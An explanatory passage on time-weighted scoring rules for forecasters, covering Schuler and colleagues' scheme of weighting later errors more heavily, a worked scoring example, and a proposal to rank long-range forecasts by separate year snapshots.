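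Schuler and colleagues give more weight to later errors because they think late mistakes are harder to excuse. Suppose an event happens, and one forecaster said 20% in the first half of the question and 80% in the second, while another said the reverse. An ordinary average of squared errors gives both 0.34. If the second half counts twice as much, the first forecaster gets 0.24 and the other 0.44. Schuler and colleagues think that someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at first. They tested several such rules on 498 questions and 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and recommend one in which the weight rises steadily with time. Superforecasters scored better under it than under the other rules.

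All these rules are proper because their weights do not depend on what happens. A bonus for being the first to predict an event would be improper, since forecasters would receive it only if the event occurred.

But weighting later forecasts more heavily suits questions that last a few months better than questions about 2040. A government planning for AI's effect on jobs needs to know whose forecasts were good in 2026, and a correct forecast made in 2039 is of little use to it. The judge can rank everyone's 2026 forecasts and everyone's 2030 forecasts separately, and publish both rankings. People who were right early will then stand out in the 2026 ranking, which will leave out anyone who waited until 2030 to make a forecast.
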